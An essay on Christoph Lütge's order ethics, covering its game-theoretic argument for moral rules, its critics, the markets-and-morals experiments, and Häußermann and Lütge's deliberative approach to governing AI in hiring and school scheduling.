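# Christoph Lütge's order ethics and its application to governing artificial intelligence

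## Why order ethics puts morality into rules and incentives

Order ethics (in German, *Ordnungsethik*) is an approach to business ethics and social philosophy. Its central thesis is that a competitive society can secure its moral aims only through rules and incentives, and that individual virtue cannot replace them. The approach grew out of the German-speaking debate on business ethics in the 1980s and 1990s. In the essay collection *Order Ethics*, Luetge and Mukerji (2016) name the philosopher Karl Homann, who held Germany's first chair of business ethics, as its main proponent. They explain the word "order" by analogy with *Ordnungspolitik*, a style of economic policy in which the state leaves individual market transactions alone and looks after the institutions around them. This style belongs to ordoliberalism, a German school of economics which holds that a strong state should set and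 enforce the rules of competition.

Homann proposed the founding theses, at first under the name "institutional ethics", and Christoph Lütge (Luetge in much of his English work) developed them further. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Lütge was an assistant professor with Homann at the University of Munich from 1999 to 2010, has been professor of business ethics at TUM since 2010, and has directed its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence since 2019. He tied the approach to the social contract tradition, argued that societies need no "moral surplus" of shared virtues on top of their rules, and defended competition on moral grounds. He later developed a version for AI, called deliberative order ethics, with Johann Jakob Häußermann.

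Both men start by asking how anyone can act morally when competitors profit from not doing so. Homann's essay *Ökonomik*, whose full title means "Economics: the continuation of ethics by other means", opens with Hegel's complaint that the philosophers of his day stopped at an "ought". Good reasons for a norm do not make people follow it. *Normetablierung, Normbefolgung, Normbestimmung* (Herms 2002), a long critique of the essay by the theologian Eilert Herms, sets out the historical claim behind Homann's argument. In families and villages, close ties kept people to the norms. Large anonymous societies have lost much of that support, and Homann thinks a moral norm prevails in them only if people expect to benefit from following it.

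In *Ordnungsethik als übergreifender methodischer Ansatz zur Analyse von bereichsethischen Fragestellungen*, Müller and Lütge (2014) give examples of how competition limits moral choice. A company cannot set wages by its own moral standard if its rivals pay the market rate. It often cannot afford to keep animals much better than its competitors do, whatever its managers believe. A Tour de France cyclist whose rivals all dope can hold out for a while but must eventually dope too or leave the race.

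### Two firms and a safety standard

In a simple example of this mechanism, two firms each decide whether to keep a safety standard that costs money. The table gives one firm's profit, using invented numbers.

| | Rival keeps the standard | Rival drops the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the standard | 3 | 1 |
| Firm drops the standard | 4 | 2 |

If the rival keeps the standard, the firm earns 4 by dropping it and only 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the firm earns 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Either way, the firm earns one unit more by dropping the standard. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop the standard and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated.

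Suppose a moral appeal persuades the managers of one firm but not those of the other. The conscientious firm earns 1, its rival earns 4, and the rival's customers still get the unsafe product. Lütge (2012), in *Wirtschaftsethik ohne Illusionen* ("Business ethics without illusions"), calls the belief that morality can survive against incentives one of the illusions of business ethics. The argument does not require everyone to be selfish. Gerlach (2002), in *Theologische Wirtschaftsethik als interdisziplinäre Aufgabe*, reports Homann's view that it is enough for there always to be a few defectors, because in a dilemma they force all the others to react.

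A penalty for dropping the standard lowers a firm's expected profit from doing so by E, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. The firm then gets 4 − E instead of 3 if the other firm keeps the standard, and 2 − E instead of 1 if the other firm drops it. Keeping the standard is therefore the better choice in both cases if E exceeds 1. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine must exceed 4. A fine of 5, for instance, gives an expected penalty of 1.25, so a firm that cheats alone averages 2.75, less than the 3 it would earn by keeping the standard. If firms look only at average profit, both will keep the standard without needing better motives. Neither then pays the fine, and each earns 3 before the cost of inspection.

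### Rules, moves and what "order" covers

The fine is part of the rules, which bind all competitors, while keeping or dropping the standard is a move that a single competitor makes within those rules. Order ethicists look for the moral defect in the rules before they look at the competitors. Müller and Lütge take three reasons for this from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, and the example illustrates all of them. First, a new rule changes the situation for everyone at once, so neither firm has to act before knowing whether the other will follow. Second, only rules allow enforcement by sanctions, and without sanctions the incentives do not change for long. Third, when the moral aim is built into the rules, competition serves it, because the firms can still compete fiercely on price and quality but no longer gain an advantage by cutting safety.

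Lütge concludes from the last reason, in *Über Sinn und Méthode einer Ordnungsethik*, that responsibility lies, in the standard case, in the rules rather than in the actions. He sees the approach's moral merit in the way it relieves individual actions of this burden, which lets a market economy perform and promote the good of all.

How much the thesis claims depends on what counts as a rule. The narrow reading takes the framework order (*Rahmenordnung*) to be the state's legal framework, which consists of constitutional rules about how to make laws and the laws themselves, such as the fine in the example. Herms objected that the framework people actually respect when they pursue their advantage also contains norms no government has set. Lütge's later work uses the wide reading. Müller and Lütge speak of formal and informal rules, and "Order Ethics: Bridging the Gap Between Contractarianism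 and Business Ethics" (Lütge, Armbrüster and Müller 2015, *Journal of Business Ethics*) includes social norms, industry codes and agreements with non-governmental organisations. A trade association that expels cheats, or customers who stop buying from them, can then deter cheating as the fine does, provided the cheat expects to lose more than 1. The wide reading makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to refute, because almost any social pressure counts as a rule.

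Schumann (2000) complained in *Systemethische Aspekte oder systemische Aspekte der Ethik* that order ethicists leave it unclear who sets the framework order and by what criteria. Order ethicists do have a definite answer about the criteria, at least.

### Mutual advantage as the test of a rule

In order ethics, a rule is justified if everyone bound by it benefits by their own standards. This test of mutual advantage places order ethics within contractualism (some of the literature says "contractarianism"), the family of theories that justify rules by the agreement of those who live under them. The test is minimal because people disagree about morality. Lütge and his co-authors ask why two people with conflicting moral convictions should give way to a third theory, such as utilitarianism, that neither of them holds. Order ethics appeals to their own interests instead. People can also agree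 more easily on general rules than on particular outcomes, since nobody knows in advance how a rule will affect them in every case.

The safety fine passes the test for the firms because each firm's payoff rises from 2 to 3. It would fail if inspection cost each firm more than 1. If "safety standard" were replaced with "high price", the same table would describe a cartel, since both firms would gain from a rule against undercutting at their customers' expense. The test therefore separates the safety rule from price-fixing only if the customers are among the parties.

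The best-known contractualist, John Rawls, had people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. Order ethicists instead follow Buchanan, who asks which rules people would still accept when they know who they are and may be unequal from the start. Müller and Lütge explain this choice by saying that it is hard to see how an agreement behind the veil should move actual people to act. Luetge and Mukerji, summarising a chapter of their volume by Ludwig Heider and Mukerji, say the main disagreement with Rawls is over the requirement that a norm can be valid only if individuals have a self-interested motive to support it. Some of Rawls's demands on the better-off may not meet that condition.

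Müller and Lütge also describe a procedure adapted from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. Each party first says which proposed rules it could accept as moral rules, then ranks those. Suppose Anton ranks rule A above B above C, Becky ranks B above A above C, and Cecille ranks B above C and cannot accept A. All three prefer B to C, so C drops out. A fails because Cecille has no moral reason to follow it. B remains, although it was not Anton's first choice. The three might never have arrived at B if each had simply defended a favourite.

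When no rule passes this first stage, Müller and Lütge fall back on rules that merely leave everyone better off, without anyone's moral endorsement. They acknowledge that people keep such rules only for fear of sanctions and rarely bother to sanction others, so monitoring costs more. In their tax example, citizens who think a tax is legitimate evade it less and reproach friends who evade it. When citizens don't think a tax is legitimate, they share tips on evasion in the pub, and in time even the tax's supporters start to listen.

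### What is left for ethics when contracts are incomplete

The example assumed that everyone knows what the standard requires and that an inspector can check it. Much of economic life instead depends on incomplete contracts, which are agreements or laws that leave duties unclear, hard to check or hard to enforce. An employment contract, for example, does not list everything a good employee or a decent employer does. An honest partner cannot be sure that the other side will not exploit the gaps, and a cautious one might refuse to sign, leaving both worse off.

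Lütge and colleagues bring back trust, fairness and integrity by treating ethics as a factor of production, alongside labour and capital. A company that credibly commits itself to fair dealing earns a reputation that makes profitable but incomplete contracts possible. They add that a measure must also benefit others to count as ethical, and that a company in a competitive market can be expected to persist with it only if it is profitable in the long run.

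The same problem arises on a larger scale in global trade, because there is no world legislature to close the gaps. Lütge and colleagues predict that moral standards will erode quickly there unless consumers reward them. They propose that companies form associations and write rules for their own industry, while limiting the scope for free riders who enjoy the better institutions without contributing to them. They cite a study of the petroleum industry by Ingo Pies and colleagues, in which oil companies moved from treating ethics as a cost to adopting voluntary environmental and social standards and supporting a transparency initiative. The case shows that companies sometimes write such rules, but it is weaker evidence that companies follow the rules when doing so becomes expensive. Lütge and colleagues concede that company-made rules may discourage states from making necessary reforms, but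 defend such rules as a second-best solution.

### Can advantage supply the content of norms?

Herms agrees with Homann that people follow norms because it benefits them, and thinks this was true of pre-modern societies as well. But he denies that benefit can determine what the norms contain. To maximise benefit, a person must already have some idea of what counts as beneficial. Maximising selects the best option from the range of things that count as beneficial, so it cannot have set that range. Herms thinks people's convictions about what is good set the range, together with the desires that these convictions shape.

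The table supports this point. Whoever wrote it chose to count profit and assigned the values 3, 2, 4 and 1. Managers who cared enough about injured customers would write down other numbers and might see no dilemma, though their firm would still earn 1 against a ruthless rival and might not last. In *Wertungen im Konstruktionsbereich der ökonomischen Ethik*, van Aaken (2007) makes the related argument that Homann's theory itself contains value judgements and draws on ethical traditions.

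An order ethicist can answer that the theory takes people's goals as given, and that moral ideals still serve as a "heuristic", a source of ideas for better rules. Schramm (2002), in *Ethik = Ethik + Ökonomik = Ökonomik?*, takes a position between the two sides that seems about right. He defends Homann on incentives: under competition, a lone responsible actor suffers a loss and leaves the world no better, so morality needs structural support from incentives. But he finds that Homann reduces ethics as heuristic to vague wishes for a more just world, when people disagree about what kind of society they want. Herms's objection does not refute the case for sanctions, but it does defeat the more ambitious idea that people could also work out which norms to have by calculating advantage.

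Gerlach, also writing from theological ethics, attacks the place Homann gives to economics. He calls the result a "substitution model" because economics replaces ethical theory, even though moral ideas still occur in the model. He values Homann's comparison of institutions, which shows where a defector could exploit them. But he argues that self-interest does not fully explain why institutions work, because they also depend on attitudes that the model leaves out.

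Lütge replied that economics continues ethics rather than replacing it. By economics he means a general method for analysing incentives, which applies well beyond business. The method assumes self-interested actors in order to test institutions, not to describe human beings. Order ethicists still justify norms, but they do so by the advantages those norms bring. Lütge considers Gerlach's extra criteria unnecessary because the only criterion left in modern times is the consent of all, without which nobody can implement a norm.

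This is a fair answer to the charge of substitution, but the last step is weaker. Governments have implemented many norms without everyone's consent, some for centuries and by force. If consent matters, it must matter for a moral reason, and the difficulty of implementation is not one. Gerlach also has a point about attitudes. Müller and Lütge later came close to granting it when they noted that people keep rules they regard as legitimate even when breaking them would benefit them.

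### People with nothing to bargain with

Requiring a rule to benefit everyone who has a say may not protect people whose cooperation nobody needs. Some people who live beside the two factories might buy nothing from either firm, work for neither and be unable to afford a lawyer. The firms would gain nothing by including them. People with severe disabilities may be in a similar position, and so will future generations. The animals in Müller and Lütge's example cannot consent at all. Rawls's veil of ignorance was meant to address this difficulty, because people who do not know whether they will be among the weak have reason to protect them. Order ethicists gave up the veil for the sake of realism. Müller and Lütge acknowledge that purely instrumental rules therefore reflect the balance of bargaining power and change when it changes.

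Order ethicists can give three reasons why their approach may protect the weak. Healthy and prosperous people may agree to insurance against illness and poverty because they could need it themselves. Homann argues that rich countries profit when poor ones prosper. And in the first stage of Müller and Lütge's procedure, the parties judge rules by their moral convictions, which may well include concern for the weak. Each of these helps some people, but insurance does little for someone whose disability is already known when the bargaining starts, the gain from a poor country's growth may be small or distant, and protection under the third depends on the convictions of the strong.

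One could require everyone's consent, including that of the factory's neighbours, who could then veto new rules that harm them. But the firms could also veto any rule that would make them clean up at their own cost, and Lütge and colleagues accept that existing rules stay in force where parties cannot agree on a new one. The outcome then depends heavily on the starting position, and a test that looks for gains from that position cannot show that it is fair. Lütge and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach is made for situations with a joint gain to share. Where there is none, someone will have to call for sharing and sacrifice, and they leave open whether that works. The people with least to offer would thus depend on the sort of moral appeal that order ethicists expect to fail under competition.

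## Whether societies and markets depend on shared virtues

Many political philosophers think that citizens need some shared moral quality as well as good rules. Such a quality, which Lütge calls a "moral surplus", might help the people whom bargaining leaves out, but he thinks societies can do without it. In *Was hält eine Gesellschaft zusammen?* ("What holds a society together?", 2007) and its expanded English version, *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus* (2015), Lütge argues that every such surplus faces a dilemma. Society is stable without the surplus when people gain by keeping the rules, but the surplus erodes when they gain by breaking them, because people who keep losing to less scrupulous rivals eventually copy them.

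Globalisation makes the argument more urgent. Lütge thinks a theory that requires little of human nature is more likely to be accepted across cultures than one that relies on particular virtues. He argues against moral surplus in *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus*, although some booksellers' pages for the book print an endorsement by Lindsay J. Thompson of Johns Hopkins University that credits him with arguing for it.

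### Five proposals for what holds a society together

Jürgen Habermas relies on rational motivation, people's readiness to act on what they have come to accept in open argument. He distinguishes strategic action, in which people use words to get their way, from communicative action, in which they try to reach an understanding. A good reason to think society needs communicative action is that even bargaining depends on it. If the two firms in the safety example are to agree on a fine, each must be able to believe what the other says about costs, which it has no reason to do if the other is bluffing.

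In a lecture in Nanjing, *Marktwirtschaft und Ethik* (2007) ("Market economy and ethics"), Lütge accepts that people have the rational motivation Habermas describes and the sense of justice John Rawls relies on, but he asks how long either can last among people who repeatedly feel exploited. A manager convinced by the argument for the safety standard still earns 1 while a rival earns 4, and the same will happen next year.

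Rawls uses "sense of justice" to mean a settled desire to act on fair principles. In his later work he hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people of different religions and philosophies support the same principles, each for their own reasons. He argued that such a consensus would be more stable than a bargain, because a bargain lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, whereas citizens with a sense of justice do not reopen the terms when they become stronger. Müller and Lütge admitted that purely instrumental rules have the same weakness as bargains.

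In *オルドヌンク倫理学の哲学的基礎・近年の新展開とその理論的課題*, a study of the philosophical foundations of order ethics, Akira Shibata (2021) explains that Lütge objects to Rawls's idea of justice because it abstracts from people's actual interests and no institution or sanction guarantees it. Rawls has a partial reply, since he expected people to acquire a sense of justice by growing up under just institutions and seeing others do their part. If he is right, good rules produce the virtue that helps sustain them, and Lütge's objection applies mainly where the rules are bad or badly enforced.

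David Gauthier is closer to order ethics because he starts from self-interest alone. He relies on a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, even when cheating them would earn more, which he calls constrained maximisation. The disposition can be profitable because reliable partners find one another. Suppose half of all firms have it, firms meet at random, and the payoffs are those of the safety example. Two constrained firms recognise each other with probability p and then earn 3 each. A cheat deceives a constrained firm with probability q, in which case the cheat earns 4 and the constrained firm earns 1. In all other meetings both firms earn 2. A constrained firm then averages 2 + p/2 − q/2 and a cheat averages 2 + q, so constrained firms earn more only if p is more than three times q.

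Villagers who have known one another for years may well meet that condition. In a large anonymous market, cheats learn to look honest and q rises. Gauthier considered sanctions a political solution and wanted a moral one, in which people comply voluntarily. According to Shibata, order ethicists reply that moral behaviour needs support from rules and institutions. The calculation supports their view for anonymous markets, but also shows that the disposition can survive without sanctions where people can judge character well.

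In his later work, James Buchanan defended a work ethic and a habit of saving. This makes him an awkward target for order ethicists, who took from him the idea that people agree more easily on rules than on outcomes. People who work more enlarge the market and so allow finer specialisation, but they receive only part of the resulting gain. Moral approval of hard work can supply the missing part of the incentive. Lütge's dilemma would be that people would need no work ethic if pay rewarded them for the whole benefit, and that if it does not, they give part of the benefit away every day while others do less. The second half of the dilemma is less convincing here than for the two firms, because hard workers do not usually lose their livelihoods to idle colleagues.

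The game theorist Ken Binmore relies on empathy, by which he means the ability to see a situation from another person's position and compare it with one's own. Empathy in this sense doesn't require kindness, and a swindler needs it too. Luetge finds it the only surplus that at least partly escapes the dilemma. The likely reason is that empathy can help people choose between arrangements that already serve their interests. Suppose inspecting the two firms costs 1 in total. The safety rule raises each firm's profit from 2 to 3 before that cost, so both gain from any split in which each pays something. Mutual advantage therefore doesn't determine how much each should pay. Managers who can imagine each other's position may agree to pay half each. Each firm then earns 2.5, and neither gains by abandoning the agreement, which would return its profit to 2.

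No incentive works against empathy in this case, so it does not erode. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because a powerful firm may fully understand its rival's position and still insist on paying almost nothing. Shibata raises a similar difficulty with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Everyone benefits from having one, but incentives cannot explain why a country chose the left or the right. The explanation has to come from history and culture, which order ethicists cannot easily derive from self-interest.

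### Can rules work without any prior disposition?

Lütge titled the conclusion of *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus* "Normativity ex nihilo?" (can norms come from nothing?). He also wrote a chapter on the issue, "Order Ethics and the Problem of Social Glue", for the 2016 volume. In his Nanjing lecture, he answers directly that obeying a rule is an investment. People give up the gain from a single violation because they expect larger gains from an order that lasts. They don't need to love justice to do this, as long as they take a sufficiently long view of their own interests.

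The answer is weakest for violations that nobody sees. Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, restates in modern terms the problem raised by Plato's story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible: people who need not fear sanctions will enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing to it. If inspectors catch only one violation in a hundred, the fine in the safety example must exceed 100 to deter cheating, which is more than thirty times what an honest firm earns. Most firms would go bankrupt before paying it. The investment motive doesn't prevent hidden violations either, because a single one hardly damages the order and the damage falls mostly on others, while the cheat keeps the whole gain. Inspectors face a similar temptation when a firm offers them a bribe, and a second inspector would face it too.

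Making and repairing rules takes effort too. Lütge advises companies that cannot solve a moral problem alone to persuade the state or another body to bind all competitors. Suppose a campaign for the safety fine costs 1.5, and each of the two firms would gain 1 from the fine. Together they would gain more than the campaign costs, but neither would pay for it alone, and each would like the other to start. A manager who cares about injured customers might start anyway. Lütge's argument about erosion barely applies to such a person, because a single sacrifice does not have to survive years of competition.

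Shibata adds that recent order ethicists speak of investing in trust and of long-term benefit without saying how long the term is or how large the return must be, so the willingness to invest could itself be a moral surplus. He also cites the economist Samuel Bowles against the approach. In Bowles's best-known example, a day-care centre introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and late pickups doubled, apparently because paying relieved the parents of their guilt.

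The example counts against both halves of Lütge's dilemma, although an order ethicist could say that the fine was too small. Before the fine, guilt had kept lateness at half its later level, so it was not superfluous, and it had lasted even though parents could gain time by being late. An incentive meant to support it eventually weakened it. But the parents were not competing with one another, whereas a conscientious firm can lose its market to competitors. Lütge's argument is convincing for virtues that put people at a lasting disadvantage against competitors, and much less convincing for virtues that require little sacrifice or are exercised only once.

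Lütge himself allows character some role when he relies on trust to fill the gaps in incomplete contracts. In the Nanjing lecture, he adds that people's readiness to trust depends heavily on the institutions around them, and he wants institutions to encourage it. This position is sensible, but in taking it he concedes that rules work partly by cultivating attitudes.

### The moral case for competition

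Even supporters of the market have worried about its effect on these attitudes. Klump (2024), in *Markets, Institutions, and Morality*, recalls that Wilhelm Röpke, a strong supporter of economic liberalism, repeatedly warned that markets might destroy the morality of those who take part in them. Lütge (2019), in *The Ethics of Competition*, argues, by contrast, that more intense competition can serve ethical goals. He distinguishes competition from greed, capitalism and fighting. In his view, it needs rules to be stable, and its moral value lies in its results for the whole system, such as innovation and enterprise. He thinks much of the hostility to competition comes from zero-sum thinking, the assumption that one person's gain must be another's loss. He extends his defence of competition from markets to schools, nursing care, politics and the environment.

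Lütge argues mainly against an ethics of moderation, which calls for restraint in the pursuit of profit and would slow competition. He traces it to economies before the modern age, which hardly grew, so a person could become very rich only at the expense of others. Aristotle's and the scholastics' ban on interest, and Luther's attack on trade and usury, made sense under those conditions. Modern economies grow, and people can enrich themselves in ways that also benefit others. Lütge therefore considers the pursuit of profit justified, and even required, if companies obey the framework order and give those affected by their actions benefits they would not otherwise have had.

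The explanation is plausible for goods that people can produce in larger quantities. It is less plausible where the total is fixed, as with fish stocks or the emissions a climate target permits. In such cases, Lütge could still reject appeals to individual restraint and call for a binding limit, which would require moderation by rule.

Domènec Melé, a business ethicist at the University of Navarra, reviewed the book in 2020. He agreed that ethics should not stop at individual behaviour and found many of Lütge's arguments convincing, but he complained that Lütge hardly explains what makes a benefit "ethical". He doubted that people's agreement on what to call beneficial would be an adequate account of morality. He also objected that Lütge views ethics entirely from the outside and ignores how virtues form the character of people who compete. Melé preferred an ethics based on human goods, virtues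 and the common good.

The first complaint resembles Herms's point that people cannot calculate advantage without some idea of what is worth having. The second matters even to a reader who accepts the contractualist test, because a system with good results might still make people morally worse, and rules that depend on trust would then work less well.

### What the mouse experiments found

Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether markets weaken moral restraint in an experiment that *Science* published in 2013. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, then chose between money and the life of a mouse. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that were due to die anyway, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less.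 Another 72 people were split into pairs of one buyer and one seller, and the mouse died if the pair agreed on how to divide €20. Of these sellers, 72 percent were willing to trade for €10 or less.

In a larger market, seven buyers faced nine sellers. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 76 percent of people were willing to trade and that the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

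In *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, a letter to *Science*, Luetge and Rusch (2013) praised the design of Falk and Szech's experiment but rejected its general conclusion. They pointed out that markets can also improve conduct, for instance by lowering the returns of sellers who discriminate against some customers. They argued that the moral effects of real markets depend mostly on the regulatory framework, and that the experiment did not show which alternative to markets would do less harm. Falk and Szech replied in the same issue that they did not question market economies as such. They said they had studied harm to third parties and had left out regulatory detail to reach more general conclusions.

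Both sides have a point. The experiment had no rule against killing the mice, and such a rule would have saved all of them. But the mice took no part in the bargaining and gained nothing from the trade, so the market failed Lütge's own second condition for justified profit. Since the mice couldn't bargain for a rule to protect them, someone else would have to want one on their behalf.

Falk and Szech also suggested why people agreed to trade. Seeing others trade made it seem acceptable, two parties could share the guilt, and traders in a large market could tell themselves that someone else would trade if they did not. This last thought is close to the order ethicists' argument that a lone conscientious firm achieves nothing. It was partly true in the market with two spare sellers. It was false in the two-person market, where either person could save the mouse by refusing, but sellers there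 were still much more willing to let the mouse die than people who decided alone.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the results supported the opposite conclusion. They regarded the individual choice at a fixed price as more like a market, and proposed counting dead mice instead of willing sellers. By that count, the two-person market, where 47.7 percent of mice died, differed little from individual choice, where 45.9 percent did. Falk and Szech (2015), in *Institutions and morals*, replied that a trade needs two willing people. If each had been as willing as the individual deciders, only about 21 percent of the mice (0.459 × 0.459) would have died. In the larger market, 70 percent of the mice at risk died, significantly more than in individual decisions.

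A more serious problem was that the individual deciders chose once, whereas the market participants traded for ten rounds and counted as willing if they accepted a low enough price in any of them. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from that of repeated choice. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate. The table gives the share of participants who, in at least one round, accepted 10 francs or less to forgo the donation.

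| | Individual decision | Two-person market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right cells reproduces Falk and Szech's result. The difference within each row is small and not statistically significant, so repetition explains the gap better than the market does. Bartling and colleagues conclude only that neither experiment shows that markets erode moral values, which leaves open the possibility that they sometimes do.

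The result only partly supports Lütge. It removes a well-known piece of evidence against markets and fits his view that situations strongly affect conduct. But it does not show moral motives wearing away under repeated temptation, as he claims they do. The share of willing participants stayed roughly level from round to round. In the ten-round version, about 40 percent of the individual deciders never changed their price. The others moved between stricter and laxer choices, perhaps because they felt that one good deed excused a lapse. However, ten rounds in a laboratory are a poor substitute for years of losing customers to a ruthless rival.

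Character mattered as well. According to figures from the original article, reproduced in *Markets Tempt*, 22.2 percent of traders in the two-person mouse market and 24.1 percent in the larger one never traded. Among people deciding alone from a list of prices, 27.1 percent refused even €50. Order ethicists can accept this, since a few defectors are enough for their argument. But those who refused kept their standards under the same rules as everyone else, and an account of conduct based only on incentives does not explain why.

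### Punishment after a contest

Lütge also co-authored research on how competition affects competitors. In Jauernig, Uhl and Lütge (2016), *Competition-induced punishment of winners and losers*, pairs of participants raced to solve calculations. Participants could then destroy part of another person's money. The researchers varied whether the target was the direct opponent or someone else, to distinguish a grudge against the opponent from hostility to the other group or pleasure in destruction. They also examined how clear the victory had been. Losers were punished mainly by winners who had dominated their contests and, to a lesser degree, by especially frustrated losers, while both winners and losers punished winners.

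These findings complicate a simple defence of competition. Destroying a stranger's money after the contest does not improve one's own result in it, so the pursuit of advantage explains the behaviour poorly. The researchers draw the lesson that organisations using contests to make people work harder may have to deal with such spite. An order ethicist would recommend a rule against the destruction, but whoever writes the rule must first know that people behave this way, which a model of self-interested actors would not have predicted.

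*Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors* (Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder, 2017) provides better evidence for Lütge's emphasis on rules. In the experiment, a powerful buyer could trade with one of two sellers. Sellers punished the buyer significantly less for a low price set by an auction than for the same price dictated by the buyer. The procedure probably mattered because it affected whether sellers felt fairly treated, since a seller who cared only about money would have reacted the same way in both cases.

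## How Häußermann and Lütge apply order ethics to AI

Lütge has complained that people writing about the ethics of AI largely overlook companies. In "Business Ethics for the Digital Era", the opening chapter of *Business Ethics and Digitization* (Lütge, Uhl and colleagues, 2022), he observes that debates about data protection, fair algorithms and ethical dilemmas often leave out the business perspective, although large companies will do most of the work of putting ethics into practice. He had already made this complaint in a 2019 book chapter titled *There is not enough business ethics in the ethics of digitization*.

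In their preface, the collection's editors mention five principles for AI from the AI4People initiative: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explainability. They think such principles need concepts from business ethics to become tangible. An employer that accepts the principle of justice still doesn't know how much to spend on checking its hiring software, or what to do if its competitors spend nothing.

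Lütge's chapter describes a well-known case of this kind, in which Amazon tested software that ranked job applicants. The software had learned from the company's past hires, most of whom were men, and it put mostly men at the top. Deleting gender from the data does not reliably remove such a bias, because other details, such as age, address or university, may correlate with gender. Lütge advises companies to choose their training data very carefully. This is sensible, but it is not yet order ethics, since it means each company should take this trouble whether or not its rivals do.

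### Five criticisms of AI ethics

Häußermann and Lütge (2022) apply order ethics to AI in *Community-in-the-loop*. They begin with five criticisms of AI ethics at the time, and hiring software can illustrate all of them.

The first problem is the neglect of business practice. A program that ranks applications does little harm in a firm whose staff read every application, but a great deal in one whose staff read only the top twenty. Someone who examines only the program will miss this difference, and will also miss that the second firm bought it to save its staff the reading.

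Häußermann and Lütge also criticise the faith in technical fixes. They argue that even a perfectly fair AI system could be ethically problematic, and it is not always clear what a perfectly fair one would do. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, the firm has 100 interviews to give, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A flawless program would invite every qualified applicant, and therefore more men than women. If the firm wants to invite equal numbers, it must turn away 10 qualified men and invite 10 unqualified women. The firm cannot settle which of these two ideas of fairness to use by improving the code. Whichever it chooses, applicants may still object that the program searched their social media accounts or that nobody told them why they failed.

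The third criticism is that AI ethics concentrates on individuals, such as the engineer who should write responsible code. An engineer who refuses to build a dubious feature may just be replaced by someone who will build it. Mühlhoff (2025) also makes this criticism in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, accusing ethics of "fetishising" the individual moral agent, but he is worried about power, whereas Häußermann and Lütge are worried about competition.

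Their remaining criticisms concern implementation and law. Companies and public bodies had published many principles without giving anyone much reason to follow them. It was also unclear whether ethics should help prepare legislation, fill gaps in it or replace it. A company can exploit this uncertainty by presenting a voluntary code as proof that no law is necessary.

Some of this is out of date, as companies now receive more attention. In the *Swiss Journal of Business*, for example, Obermann, Lupp and Wilkens (2026) published a typology of the AI guidelines of companies in the DAX40, the index of Germany's leading shares. But more attention to companies does not by itself solve the problem of implementation. Alpsancar (2023) divides the self-regulation of AI into setting rules, following them and checking compliance. She argues that each constantly requires moral reflection, and that conditions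 inside organisations leave very little room for it.

### A rule for a whole class of uses

The title *Community-in-the-loop* plays on "human in the loop", the practice of having a person check a machine's decisions. Häußermann and Lütge want a community to settle beforehand what kind of decisions the machine should make. They treat the ethical problems of AI as conflicts between the values of different groups, and call their way of resolving them deliberative order ethics.

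Häußermann and Lütge argue, roughly, that an AI-based business practice creates an economic community of the people responsible for the practice and the people it affects. The members discuss the practice's drawbacks and benefits and look for a trade-off that leaves each of them better off. They then turn the trade-off into a rule for all uses of that kind. This last step makes the approach a form of order ethics, because the rule binds all competitors.

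Häußermann and Lütge use a case from Boston to show how trade-offs can cause conflict even when the software does what its users want. In 2017, the city's public schools adopted new starting times that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had calculated with an algorithm. The schools wanted to start later for teenagers, so that they could sleep longer, and to spend less on buses. Since the same buses serve several schools, many younger children would have had to start earlier. Parents whose working day depended on the old times protested, and the schools dropped the plan.

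These parents objected to the balance between the aims, so a more accurate algorithm would not have satisfied them. Deliberation beforehand might have revealed this and led to a slower change or help with childcare. But deliberation might also have failed. If an existing timetable favours some neighbourhoods, families there will lose from a fairer one, and the test of mutual advantage lets them block it unless somebody compensates them.

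### The hiring example worked through

Hiring suits the proposal better because the parties have more to exchange. The participants would include employers, applicants and the companies that make the software. They might consider a rule for all software that ranks job applicants. Employers would have to give reasons for a rejection, have a person review it on request and let outside auditors look for bias. In return, applicants would let employers keep their data for the audits and for improving the software. The table lists what each side might gain and lose.

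| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Trust, more suitable applicants, better data | Cost of reviews and audits, slower hiring |
| Applicants | Reasons, a human review, less hidden bias | Some privacy |
| Software makers | One standard to build to, more confident customers | Some secrecy, cost of adapting their products |

An invented example shows why the rule has to cover the whole industry. Suppose the safeguards cost an employer €3 per application, and the applicants' trust and data are worth €3.50. Applicants can't tell which employers keep their promises, so they trust employers only if nearly all of them do. If all employers follow the rule, each gains €0.50 per application. An employer who follows it alone pays €3 and gets nothing back, so no employer would start alone. Applicants would also benefit from the rule. The reasons and the review might be worth €4 to an applicant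 and the lost privacy might cost €1, for a gain of €3.

A recruitment agency that started alone would have to charge its clients more and keep them waiting longer. Some would move to a cheaper rival, and applicants would then face the rival's software. Even if all employers agreed to the rule, each would still be tempted to cheat, because an employer who cheats while the others comply keeps the €3.50 and saves the €3. A state or the industry itself would therefore have to enforce the rule.

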